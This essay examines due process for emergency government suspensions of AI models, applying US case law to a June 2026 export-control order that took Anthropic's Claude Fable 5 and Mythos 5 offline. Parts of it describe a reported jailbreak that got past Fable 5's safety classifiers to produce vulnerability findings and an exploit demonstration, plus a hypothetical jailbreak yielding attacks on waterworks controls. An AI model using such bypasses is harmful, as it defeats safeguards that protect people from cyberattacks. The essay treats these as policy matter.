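# Due process for emergency suspension of deployed frontier AI models

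## Emergency suspension and the basic rules of due process

An emergency suspension is a government order that immediately stops the supply or use of a product, before the hearing that would normally come first. American officials have used such orders for more than a century, at first against spoiled food and later against drugs, pesticides, aircraft and coal mines. In June 2026, a US order took two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. Both were frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

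"Due process" is the American name for the fair procedure that a government owes people and companies before it takes their life, liberty or property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires it of the federal government, and the Fourteenth requires it of the states. An emergency suspension strains this principle because officials act before hearing the company's objections, since the harm could occur before a hearing ends. Officials are sometimes wrong, and the company and its customers bear the losses until someone corrects the error.

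An emergency suspension halts a product already in use, on evidence that nobody has tested in a hearing, for a period that officials at least describe as temporary. Other ways of removing a product or keeping it off the market raise different legal issues. A company that voluntarily withdraws its own product owes nobody a hearing, since due process binds only governments. A permanent ban ends the right to sell, so the full hearing has to come before the ban becomes final. When a regulator refuses to approve a launch, no customer depends on the product yet, and the applicant can usually argue its case while it waits.

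### Switching off a model

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls. The weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work, stay on those computers. A user's app sends a request over the internet and receives an answer. To switch the model off, the operator stops passing requests to it and disables the access keys that customers' software uses. Requests then fail or go to another model. If several cloud companies offer the same model, each has to do this on its own systems. The operator can reverse the shutdown later. It can also take smaller steps, such as cutting off one country, one group of accounts or one feature, or tightening the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers it judges dangerous.

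Anyone who has downloaded a model's released weights has a complete working copy that runs without any contact with the developer, and can duplicate it, alter it and pass it on under a new name. A government can order the developer and the download sites to stop distributing the files, and it can forbid people to use them, but it cannot remotely turn off the copies people already have. An emergency suspension of released weights therefore mostly affects people who do not have the model yet.

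### Four questions about any suspension

The evidentiary threshold is how strong the evidence of danger must be before officials may act. Several US laws express it as an "imminent hazard", though the exact wording and meaning differ from law to law.

Officials can notify the company of a suspension order before issuing it or at the same time. The notice is of little use unless it gives the grounds for the order.

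Post-suspension review may be a hearing, a reconsideration by the agency or a court case. It matters who reviews the order and how soon, and especially whether anyone can grant a stay, which puts the order on hold during the review.

Restoration covers the procedure for bringing the product back and the conditions for its return, such as a repair, a new test or the passing of a date.

The threshold for suspension, the timing of review and the speed of restoration should be considered together. A low threshold is easier to defend when a review follows within days, and a suspension that later evidence or a court shows to have been unjustified does less harm when the model is restored quickly.

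### Why the hearing normally comes first

The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981) that due process ordinarily requires "some kind of hearing" before the government takes a significant property interest. A later hearing can restore a licence or a payment, but it cannot always repair the harm done in the meantime. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court required a hearing much like a trial before a state cut off welfare payments, because a family wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while it waited.

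The U.S. Supreme Court has allowed the government to act before holding a hearing where waiting is itself dangerous. It worded this exception most carefully in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), where it said that an important government interest, together with substantial assurance that the action is not baseless, may "in limited cases demanding prompt action" justify postponing the hearing. Under that wording, urgency is not enough unless officials also have some reason to think they are right.

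For deciding how much procedure a situation calls for, American courts use a balance from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that his disability appeared to have ended. He disagreed in writing. The payments stopped, and he sued for a hearing before the cut-off. The Court weighed three factors:

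1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away in error, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that additional procedure would cost.

The Court ruled against Eldridge. His private interest was real, since more than a year could pass between the cut-off and a decision after a hearing, but he would receive full back pay if he won, and eligibility did not depend on financial need. On the risk of error, the Court noted that the decision to end benefits rested mainly on medical reports, which a claimant can answer in writing. The parties disputed how often the agency erred, with figures ranging from 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions to 3.3% overall, and the Court treated neither figure as decisive. The government's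 interest was in avoiding the cost of hearings on demand and of benefits paid to ineligible people in the meantime. Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought the majority was guessing about hardship, noting that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession.

Two facts limit what the case can support in an emergency. Eldridge knew the grounds and had a chance to reply before he lost anything, and the only dispute was whether he should also have had an oral hearing. Back pay could also make up for most of what he lost in the meantime. A company whose product is taken off the market may have neither advantage.

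### Five cases in which officials acted first

In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the oldest of the leading cases, the U.S. Supreme Court held that inspectors could destroy unfit food without a prior hearing. In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors told the company that forty-seven barrels of poultry it was storing had gone bad and demanded them for destruction. When the company refused, the officials stopped its whole business, with about two million dollars' worth of goods in the warehouse. The company argued that there was no emergency, because frozen poultry would keep for three months and a hearing could take place in that time. The Court replied that somebody would have to guard the barrels meanwhile, at some expense and perhaps without success, and largely left it to the legislature to decide whether to require a hearing first.

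The owner could sue afterward, and because the inspectors' finding did not bind him, the officials would have to prove to a jury that the food had been unfit. The company reasonably objected that destroying the poultry would also destroy the evidence. The justices called the officials' conduct regarding the closed warehouse "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", though the company's lawyer had chosen not to press that point. The decision therefore supports swift action against the dangerous goods but does not support shutting down everything around them.

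In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court extended summary action to a product that nobody called dangerous, a food supplement named Nutrilite. It was sold with a booklet whose 1947 version claimed benefits for ailments from asthma to deafness, and federal officials considered the booklet misleading even after revisions. Between September and December 1948, the government seized shipments eleven times and filed a separate court action for each seizure. The Court upheld the law that allowed these seizures once an official had found probable cause, without a prior hearing. The company would get its hearing in the court actions, which it could ask to combine into one trial. The Court held that a hearing "at some stage" is enough when only property is at stake, though it conceded that repeated seizures can damage a business irreparably.

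Justice Jackson's dissent identifies the weak point in the majority's decision. After a long trial, the trial court had found that the government filed so many actions to harass the company and injure its trade before any court could decide the dispute. The majority neither rejected that finding nor addressed it. The government's complaint about Nutrilite may well have had merit. The National Library of Medicine's *Action to enjoin and restrain interstate shipment of Nutrilite Food Supplement* (1951) records that a separate suit against the company ended in an injunction by consent. That outcome does not answer Jackson's objection, which concerned the use of fast action as a penalty.

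*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) put a limit on delay. In June 1976, a urine test found a drug in a harness racehorse trained by John Barchi in New York. Barchi protested his innocence and two lie-detector tests supported him, but the state suspended his licence for fifteen days, starting sixteen days after he learned of the result. The U.S. Supreme Court found no fault with the order itself. The state needed only probable cause for an interim suspension, and an expert's statement was enough, "although untested and not beyond error". State rules also presumed that a trainer whose horse had drugs in its system had at least been careless.

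All nine justices found New York's review process unconstitutional. State law set no date for the hearing, gave the racing board thirty days after it to decide, and kept the suspension in force throughout, so Barchi would probably have served the whole fifteen days before the state had to prove anything. The majority required a hearing that would begin and finish "without appreciable delay". Four justices, led by Justice Brennan, stressed that even a short suspension can have lasting effects, because owners move their horses to another trainer and often leave them there. They also doubted that the suspension was urgent, since the state had taken sixteen days to impose it.

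In *Hodel*, the statute itself supplied most of the safeguards. Congress had told the Interior Department to halt surface mining at once where a violation created an immediate danger to the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. Congress had in mind the 1972 collapse of a coal-waste dam at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, which killed 124 people. The statute defined a danger as imminent if a rational person would not stay exposed to it for the time needed to fix it. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief and had to receive an answer within five days. The order lapsed after thirty days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the site. *Title 30* of the U.S. Code also allows a court reviewing the order to grant temporary relief, subject to conditions.

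A lower court had found this inadequate. Inspectors had issued three orders against one company that were overturned on appeal, and the company had suffered significant losses. The Supreme Court took the three reversals as a sign that the review worked, but said that a pattern of abuse and arbitrary action might lead to a different outcome. It also refused to shorten the five-day deadline for a reply to twenty-four hours, because no one had shown that the faster reply was feasible. This reasoning does little for a company that has already lost money because of mistaken orders. Still, of the five schemes, this one comes closest to answering all four questions in advance. It defines the danger, offers a quick route to interim relief, provides a hearing, and sets an expiry date.

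Mallen was the president of a small bank in Kanawha, Iowa. In December 1986 a federal grand jury indicted him for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures bank deposits. The FDIC suspended him in January without a hearing. By law he could have a hearing within thirty days of requesting one and a decision within sixty days after that, for a total of at most ninety days. He argued that this was too slow. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It said that in judging a delay, courts should consider the importance of the private interest and the harm the delay does to it, the government's reason for the delay, and the likelihood that the interim decision was mistaken.

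That last consideration weighed most heavily against Mallen. A grand jury, independent of the agency, had already found probable cause. The indictment had also damaged his reputation before the agency suspended him. The Court added that haste may hurt the suspended person too, because an agency in doubt may simply leave the order in place. Companies seldom make this argument.

### What the cases leave open

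These decisions set no fixed time limit. Fifteen days was too long when the entire penalty would run out before a hearing, but ninety days was acceptable when an independent body had found probable cause. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), about a suspension without pay, the U.S. Supreme Court again considered the length and finality of the loss. More recently, in *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), about cars that police had seized under forfeiture laws, the Court held that the state must hold a timely forfeiture hearing, but that owners have no constitutional right to an earlier, separate hearing on whether the police may keep the car in the meantime. The Constitutional Accountability Center, which filed a brief in the case, objects on its *Culley v. Marshall* page that innocent owners may go without their cars for weeks or months.

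The cases offer even less guidance on restoration. A trainer's suspension ends on a set date, a banker's may end with an acquittal, and the owner of destroyed poultry can only hope for money. None of the five decisions establishes what a company must repair before its product may return, or who should check the repair, so legislatures have to write those rules.

### The European counterparts

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights contains comparable rights. Article 41 gives every person the right to be heard before an EU body takes an individual measure that would adversely affect them, and requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions. It applies to EU institutions and agencies, but national authorities applying EU law must give a similar hearing under the general principles of that law. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before a tribunal and a fair hearing within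 a reasonable time. Neither article has an express exception for emergencies, but Article 52 permits limits on Charter rights if they have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and are proportionate.

Proportionality means that a measure must suit its purpose, go no further than necessary, and not impose burdens that are excessive relative to its benefit. The *Mathews* balancing test concerns only procedure, but under proportionality a company can concede that the procedure was faultless and still win by showing that a narrower order would have removed the danger.

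### The *Mathews* balance and an imagined model suspension

Suppose an outside testing team reports a jailbreak, a way of prompting a hosted frontier model that gets past its safeguards. The team says the jailbreak gets the model to write working attacks on the control systems of waterworks. That night, a federal agency orders the company to stop serving the model to anyone and sets no end date for the order.

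The company must first show that it has lost something the Constitution protects. *Barchi* treated a trainer's licence as property because New York could suspend it only on proof of fault. If a law lets officials withdraw a permission at their discretion, the holder's claim is weaker. We assume here that the company's contracts and business meet this requirement.

The developer's private interest is then large. Eldridge could expect back pay if he won, but a company that wins may get its model back without recovering any of its lost sales. Customers who rebuild their software around a rival's model may stay with it, much as the horse owners did. Developers also replace their frontier models often, so a ninety-day suspension could use up much of a model's commercial life.

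Suspension also harms users, such as a clinic whose record-keeping runs on the model, a small firm that has built its product on it, or a student in the middle of a thesis. They are not parties to the order, and the Constitution probably gives them no right to a hearing of their own. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing when the government withdrew the home's eligibility for public payments, because the harm to them was indirect. A court could still count users' losses as part of the public interest, which in *Mathews* included "other societal costs" beyond administrative expense, but that would stretch the passage, which concerned the costs of holding more hearings. The people who drink the water are not parties either, but the agency speaks for them. Users have only the company to speak for them,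 and its interests only partly overlap with theirs.

The risk of error depends on what the testers handed over. Prompts and answers are easy to document, and the company's engineers could rerun them within hours, so a short written exchange would catch crude mistakes, such as attack code that does not run. It would be harder to resolve a dispute over added capability, meaning what the model lets a user do that other available models and tools do not. That requires comparative testing, which the agency could reasonably leave for the later hearing. A single report from one team is also weaker support than the indictment in Mallen, and weaker than the urine test in Barchi if no prescribed procedure for such testing exists. The difference would be smaller if a second team reproduced the result.

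The government's interest in preventing an attack on a water supply is as strong a reason for speed as any in these cases. Still, giving the company advance notice would do little harm. Chicago's inspectors had to worry that the poultry would leave the warehouse, but a company that learns of a jailbreak a few hours early has no similar reason to hide anything. A leak could, however, prompt attackers to rush to use the jailbreak. If that risk is serious, the agency can give its grounds when it issues the order.

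A court applying these precedents would probably let the agency act before a hearing, provided the evidence was specific and somebody had checked it. The order's lack of an end date would be much harder to defend. The case is closer to Barchi than to Mallen because no independent finding supports the order and the loss grows by the day. This suggests that a hearing and a decision should follow within days or a few weeks.

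## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The actual suspension in June 2026 also began with a reported jailbreak and an order with no end date. Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, both running on the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The company gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was the public version, and its safety classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking, including many that were probably harmless.

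### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already on bad terms. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in response. More recently, they had quarrelled over an earlier Mythos model, which Anthropic had been sharing with selected organisations since April. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials approved a list of 111 organisations, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but the episode damaged trust. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington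 Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to Claude models through its cloud business. In the days after the launch, Amazon's researchers stress-tested Fable 5, found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy brought it up on a call already scheduled for another topic. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reported instead that Amazon was responding to a request from the administration. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models,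 but the order issued the next day covered only Anthropic.

Officials began phoning Anthropic on Friday, 12 June, and the two sides give different accounts of the next few hours. A source close to the company, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), said that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked Anthropic to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes. A senior White House official told Politico, in remarks reprinted by the privacy association IAPP, that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at President Trump's direction. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that Lutnick wanted the problem resolved fast and warned Amodei that a letter was coming.

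The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and by 10 pm the company had taken both models offline. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), treats the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter. In the June reports, the deadline applied to the earlier informal demand. That fits the known times better, since Anthropic took up to about four and a half hours to shut down the models after the letter arrived.

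Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for a licence before any export or transfer of the two models, including giving a foreign national access anywhere in the world, according to the letter's main sentence, quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, as Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not specify the military uses, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and Anthropic found no specifics of the security concern in the letter. Lawyers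 still dispute whether export law covers remote use of a model, and one customer, Legion LegalTech, sued partly on the ground that it does not.

### How an order about foreign nationals became a worldwide shutdown

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic could not tell which users were American. Under US export rules, a company that reveals controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil has exported it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Blocking connections from abroad would therefore not have been enough. A Canadian student in Boston counted as a foreign user unless they had permanent US residence, and an ordinary account, with an email address and a payment card, does not show nationality or residence status. Anthropic said that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately,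 so it suspended access for everyone.

With more time, Anthropic might have found a narrower solution, such as asking business customers to certify which of their staff were US persons and restoring those accounts first. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that shutting everyone out may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. That is possible, but the company was facing criminal penalties on a Friday evening and had little reason to try a narrower approach.

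The government also wanted the worldwide effect, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. The official said that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the Commerce Department used a rule about foreign access to withdraw a product from the American market too. The danger that Lutnick named in the letter, diversion to foreign military intelligence, does not obviously justify cutting off American users such as hospitals. Officials could answer that they had asked for a full withdrawal earlier that day and that Anthropic knew what they meant. Even so, because the order did not formally suspend domestic access, officials did not have to give a written reason for cutting it off.

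Fable 5 had been out for three days, so few customers can have built much on it, although Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's other models kept running. The same order against a year-old model would have done far more damage. The partners who were using Mythos 5 to find security holes in their own systems lost a tool they could not easily replace. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that controls on such staff could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

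Commercial customers had no warning of the suspension and no say in it. Spencer Fane observes that typical contracts have a gap for suspensions of this length. It lasted much longer than the brief outages for which suppliers give credits, but usually not long enough to give customers the right to terminate.

### The dispute over the bypass

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and formerly the administration's "AI czar", gave the government's account on X on 13 June. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By Sacks's account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government reluctantly imposed the controls. Sacks accused the company of putting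 its consumer product ahead of safety. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

Anthropic denied nearly all of this. In its statement of 12 June, it said the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said it had seen the technique find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. A source close to the company told Axios for *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic never refused to resolve the issue, but a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's initial position was that "this is not a real issue".

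These accounts of the refusal may describe the same phone calls. By all accounts, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, and Anthropic did not withdraw Fable 5 before the letter came. Officials who thought they had proof of a serious flaw would take that as a refusal, but a company that wanted to see the proof would not. Anthropic's complaint about missing details is weaker than it seems because Amazon had already told the company about the bypass. Anthropic may have lacked only confirmation that the bypass was the government's reason.

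The danger posed by the bypass matters more, and it can be tested. After reviewing the Amazon report, Anthropic said the researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older one. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos.

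Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had a great deal of money at stake in the dispute. But anyone with the report could repeat them on the same public models, and no official is on record as disputing the results. The tests strongly suggest that what Amazon demonstrated gave users no added capability, but they do not establish how far the bypass could go. If the researchers tried it only on easy code, they would have found only easy flaws. To find out, someone would have to use the bypass on problems that Mythos 5 can solve and weaker models cannot. Anthropic did not describe such a test, and the officials who said the bypass opened up Mythos's full abilities did not produce one either.

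Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles, reviewed Amazon's findings as an outside expert. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), she said they involved prompts designed to support defensive work, not mass exploitation of the model. Security teams routinely write small demonstrations of a flaw to understand and repair it. Fortune (2026) adds that Anthropic had asked her for the review, and that she found the bypass easy to perform but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. That ease supports the government's case, since a dangerous bypass is worse if anybody can use it than if it takes an expert a month.

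Amazon has said little beyond a spokesperson's statement to reporters that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. The Next Web, in *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*, raised the question of commercial rivalry, since Amazon both hosts and competes with Anthropic. But Amazon had also invested at least $13 billion in the company, so it stood to lose from the order. An agency that reproduces an informant's result itself can avoid guessing at the informant's motives.

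It is unclear whether anyone did so before 5:21 pm on Friday. The obvious candidate was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing group. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he attributed it to an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. He gave no dates or results. Only about a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the letter, enough time to rerun some prompts but probably too little to compare the model with others.

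The public has learned CAISI's later opinion secondhand. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The official who spoke to Axios said CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes insufficient. Both statements could be true, since safeguards can be strong in general and still leave one known gap. But if CAISI thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, the case for removing the model from hundreds of millions of users was weak. A published CAISI report would have settled which account is right.

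### Reasons other than the jailbreak

The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards does not explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to begin with and was open only to chosen partners. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. That would explain why the order included it. However, an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company (Fortune, 2026). The White House said it had threatened export controls some weeks earlier over an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party, so Anthropic at least knew the subject was sensitive.

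*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports another reason, which an official gave Axios on the night of the order. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could do nothing about that. A better classifier would not remove a Chinese user from the partner list or patch a government computer, so the company could not know what it had to do to restore access to its models.

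Anthropic says that the government tested Fable 5 before launch and explicitly approved its release. An administration official complained that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic had publicly warned at the launch that no developer could prevent every jailbreak. If officials did approve the release, they already had that warning, and only the specific Amazon finding was new.

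### Eighteen days of talks

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, 14 June. They met CAISI researchers at the Commerce Department on Monday, and the talks ended with the controls still in place, as WIRED reported in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). Sacks had written over the weekend that the issue was serious but "should be easily resolved". Press accounts that Herrera and Nolan summarise suggest it was harder to resolve because officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists think no developer can build. Reddie, who studies security policy at Berkeley, calls this standard unattainable in practice and warns that it may be incompatible with having useful frontier models.

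The talks became more productive when they became more technical. Axios reported that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, reviewed how the models behave under stress line by line with government specialists. The NSA, the Treasury, the White House science office and the national cyber director took part. One source said the government had involved far more agencies than one would expect for a single technical issue.

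On 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted the order. He wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable 5 remained blocked. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

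Restoring the more powerful model first makes more sense if officials cared mostly about who had access than if the jailbreak was their main concern, because they could check a list of a hundred institutions but not the public.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining licence requirement in a second letter to Brown on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved partners, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for the rest of the Glasswing group, including organisations abroad.

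### Findings about danger or terms of a settlement

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that, by its own measurement, blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The figure covers only that technique, not jailbreaks in general. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

When the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests. If those tests are right, a user who repeats Amazon's experiment may get much the same help from the older model. In that case, the classifier adds safety only if the bypass could have unlocked more than Amazon showed, and otherwise it mainly adds false alarms.

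The conditions in Lutnick's second letter were broader. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic separately promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It said these promises partly continued nearly two years of cooperation.

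Most of these terms read like a settlement. A promise about future models does not make Fable 5 safer, and a duty to report malicious users would have been just as useful before the jailbreak. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), a much wider aim than closing a gap in a safeguard. Still, the government did not restore access in exchange for promises alone. Its specialists rejected the first fixes, and the agency heads gradually approved as the changes improved.

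We can't infer from the lifting of the order or from Anthropic's consent whether the suspension was mistaken. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing and was losing ground to competitors every day, so it had good reason to accept terms even if it thought there was no danger. It still maintains that the bypass allowed only routine defensive work. The government also had reason to settle, because a long ban would have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

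### Critics and defenders

Security professionals were the first to object. On Sunday, 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, published an open letter asking Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the order. SC Media gives its title as "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". Reuters counted more than 80 signatories, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, and the number soon passed 100. The signatories argued that other leading models had the same weakness and that defenders needed these tools. Many of them work for companies that use such models, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they were also well placed to judge the technical claim. The administration seems to have been unimpressed. Axios reported that it regarded one expert Anthropic had enlisted as a "radical Democrat".

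Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the administration's willingness to "arbitrarily and abruptly" remove America's best models from foreign use undermined its programme to sell American AI abroad. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach volatile and harmful to global safety efforts. Some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to have its own AI.

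The order also had defenders. The law firm Mayer Brown doubts its legal reach but makes one of the better arguments for it in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The firm writes that the finding of a risk from foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given what was publicly known about the models' offensive abilities. Anthropic had itself kept Mythos from the public because of those abilities. If officials believed that a simple prompt gave everyone access to them, they had a reason to act the same day. A Commerce Department spokesman later cited the two weeks it took to address the concerns as evidence of diligence.

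Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, according to Rozenshtein, although Sacks and a White House official insisted that the order was unrelated to the Pentagon's dispute with the company. Hegseth's remarks do not prove retaliation, but they make the suspicion harder to dismiss, as does the government's reported lack of any plan to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

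On 18 June, while both models were still offline, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the worrying capability was unique to Anthropic's models and whether the department had judged all models by the same standard. They also asked when officials first raised their concerns, whether officials gave Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem, what would have to happen before access was restored, and who would decide.

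At the July hearing, Kessler said that no other department had formally reviewed the order, and that the rules require such review for licence applications but not for "is informed" letters. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. Another member asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with the voluntary testing framework in the executive order of 2 June. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal", which made the order against Anthropic a warning to other developers, whatever its original purpose.

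### The four questions in this case

The evidentiary threshold was low, and officials never said how they had met it. The rule Lutnick cited requires an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence, a looser test than imminent danger to the public. The order relied on a report from one company, possibly supported by others, and an unknown amount of government testing. CAISI could have acted like the grand jury in *Mallen* by confirming the bypass and checking weaker models before Lutnick signed. The evidence now public would justify a short pause while CAISI did that work, but not an open-ended suspension of both models.

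Officials called Anthropic hours before the letter arrived, so the company had some notice. But a 90-minute demand without documents gave it little to answer, and the letter stated a legal ground without the facts behind it. The government could easily have sent the prompts and outputs it was relying on. Anthropic already knew of the technique from Amazon, so secrecy cannot explain why the government left them out. Users learned of the order when their access stopped.

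The order did not provide for review after the suspension. Anthropic could apply for a licence or negotiate, but either way it had to deal with the department that had ordered the suspension. There was no hearing date and no independent person who could grant a stay. Lutnick's order had no time limits like the five-day and thirty-day limits of the mining law in *Hodel*, and would have remained in force until he chose to withdraw it.

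Access was restored fairly quickly, after two weeks for the first Mythos 5 partners and nineteen days for Fable 5. But the government set no public conditions for restoring it in advance, and Spencer Fane notes that the letter lifting the controls contains no criteria for reimposing them and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal if that happens. The speed also owed much to Anthropic's ability to send a co-founder and a team of engineers to Washington, meet officials nearly every day and count on foreign governments to ask when its models would return. A small developer under the same order would have had the same formal rights but much less chance of getting its model back in three weeks.

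## How far courts can review security orders against an AI company

Fable 5 returned to service through negotiation, so no court ruled on the June order. A judge would have had to decide whether export law covers a hosted model and how far courts may question the government's reasons under a statute that excludes most judicial review.

### The legal basis of the June letter

The Commerce Department usually controls a technology by publishing a rule, which takes time and lets companies comment, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect as soon as it arrives. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers and often as a first step towards a public rule. A letter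 covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

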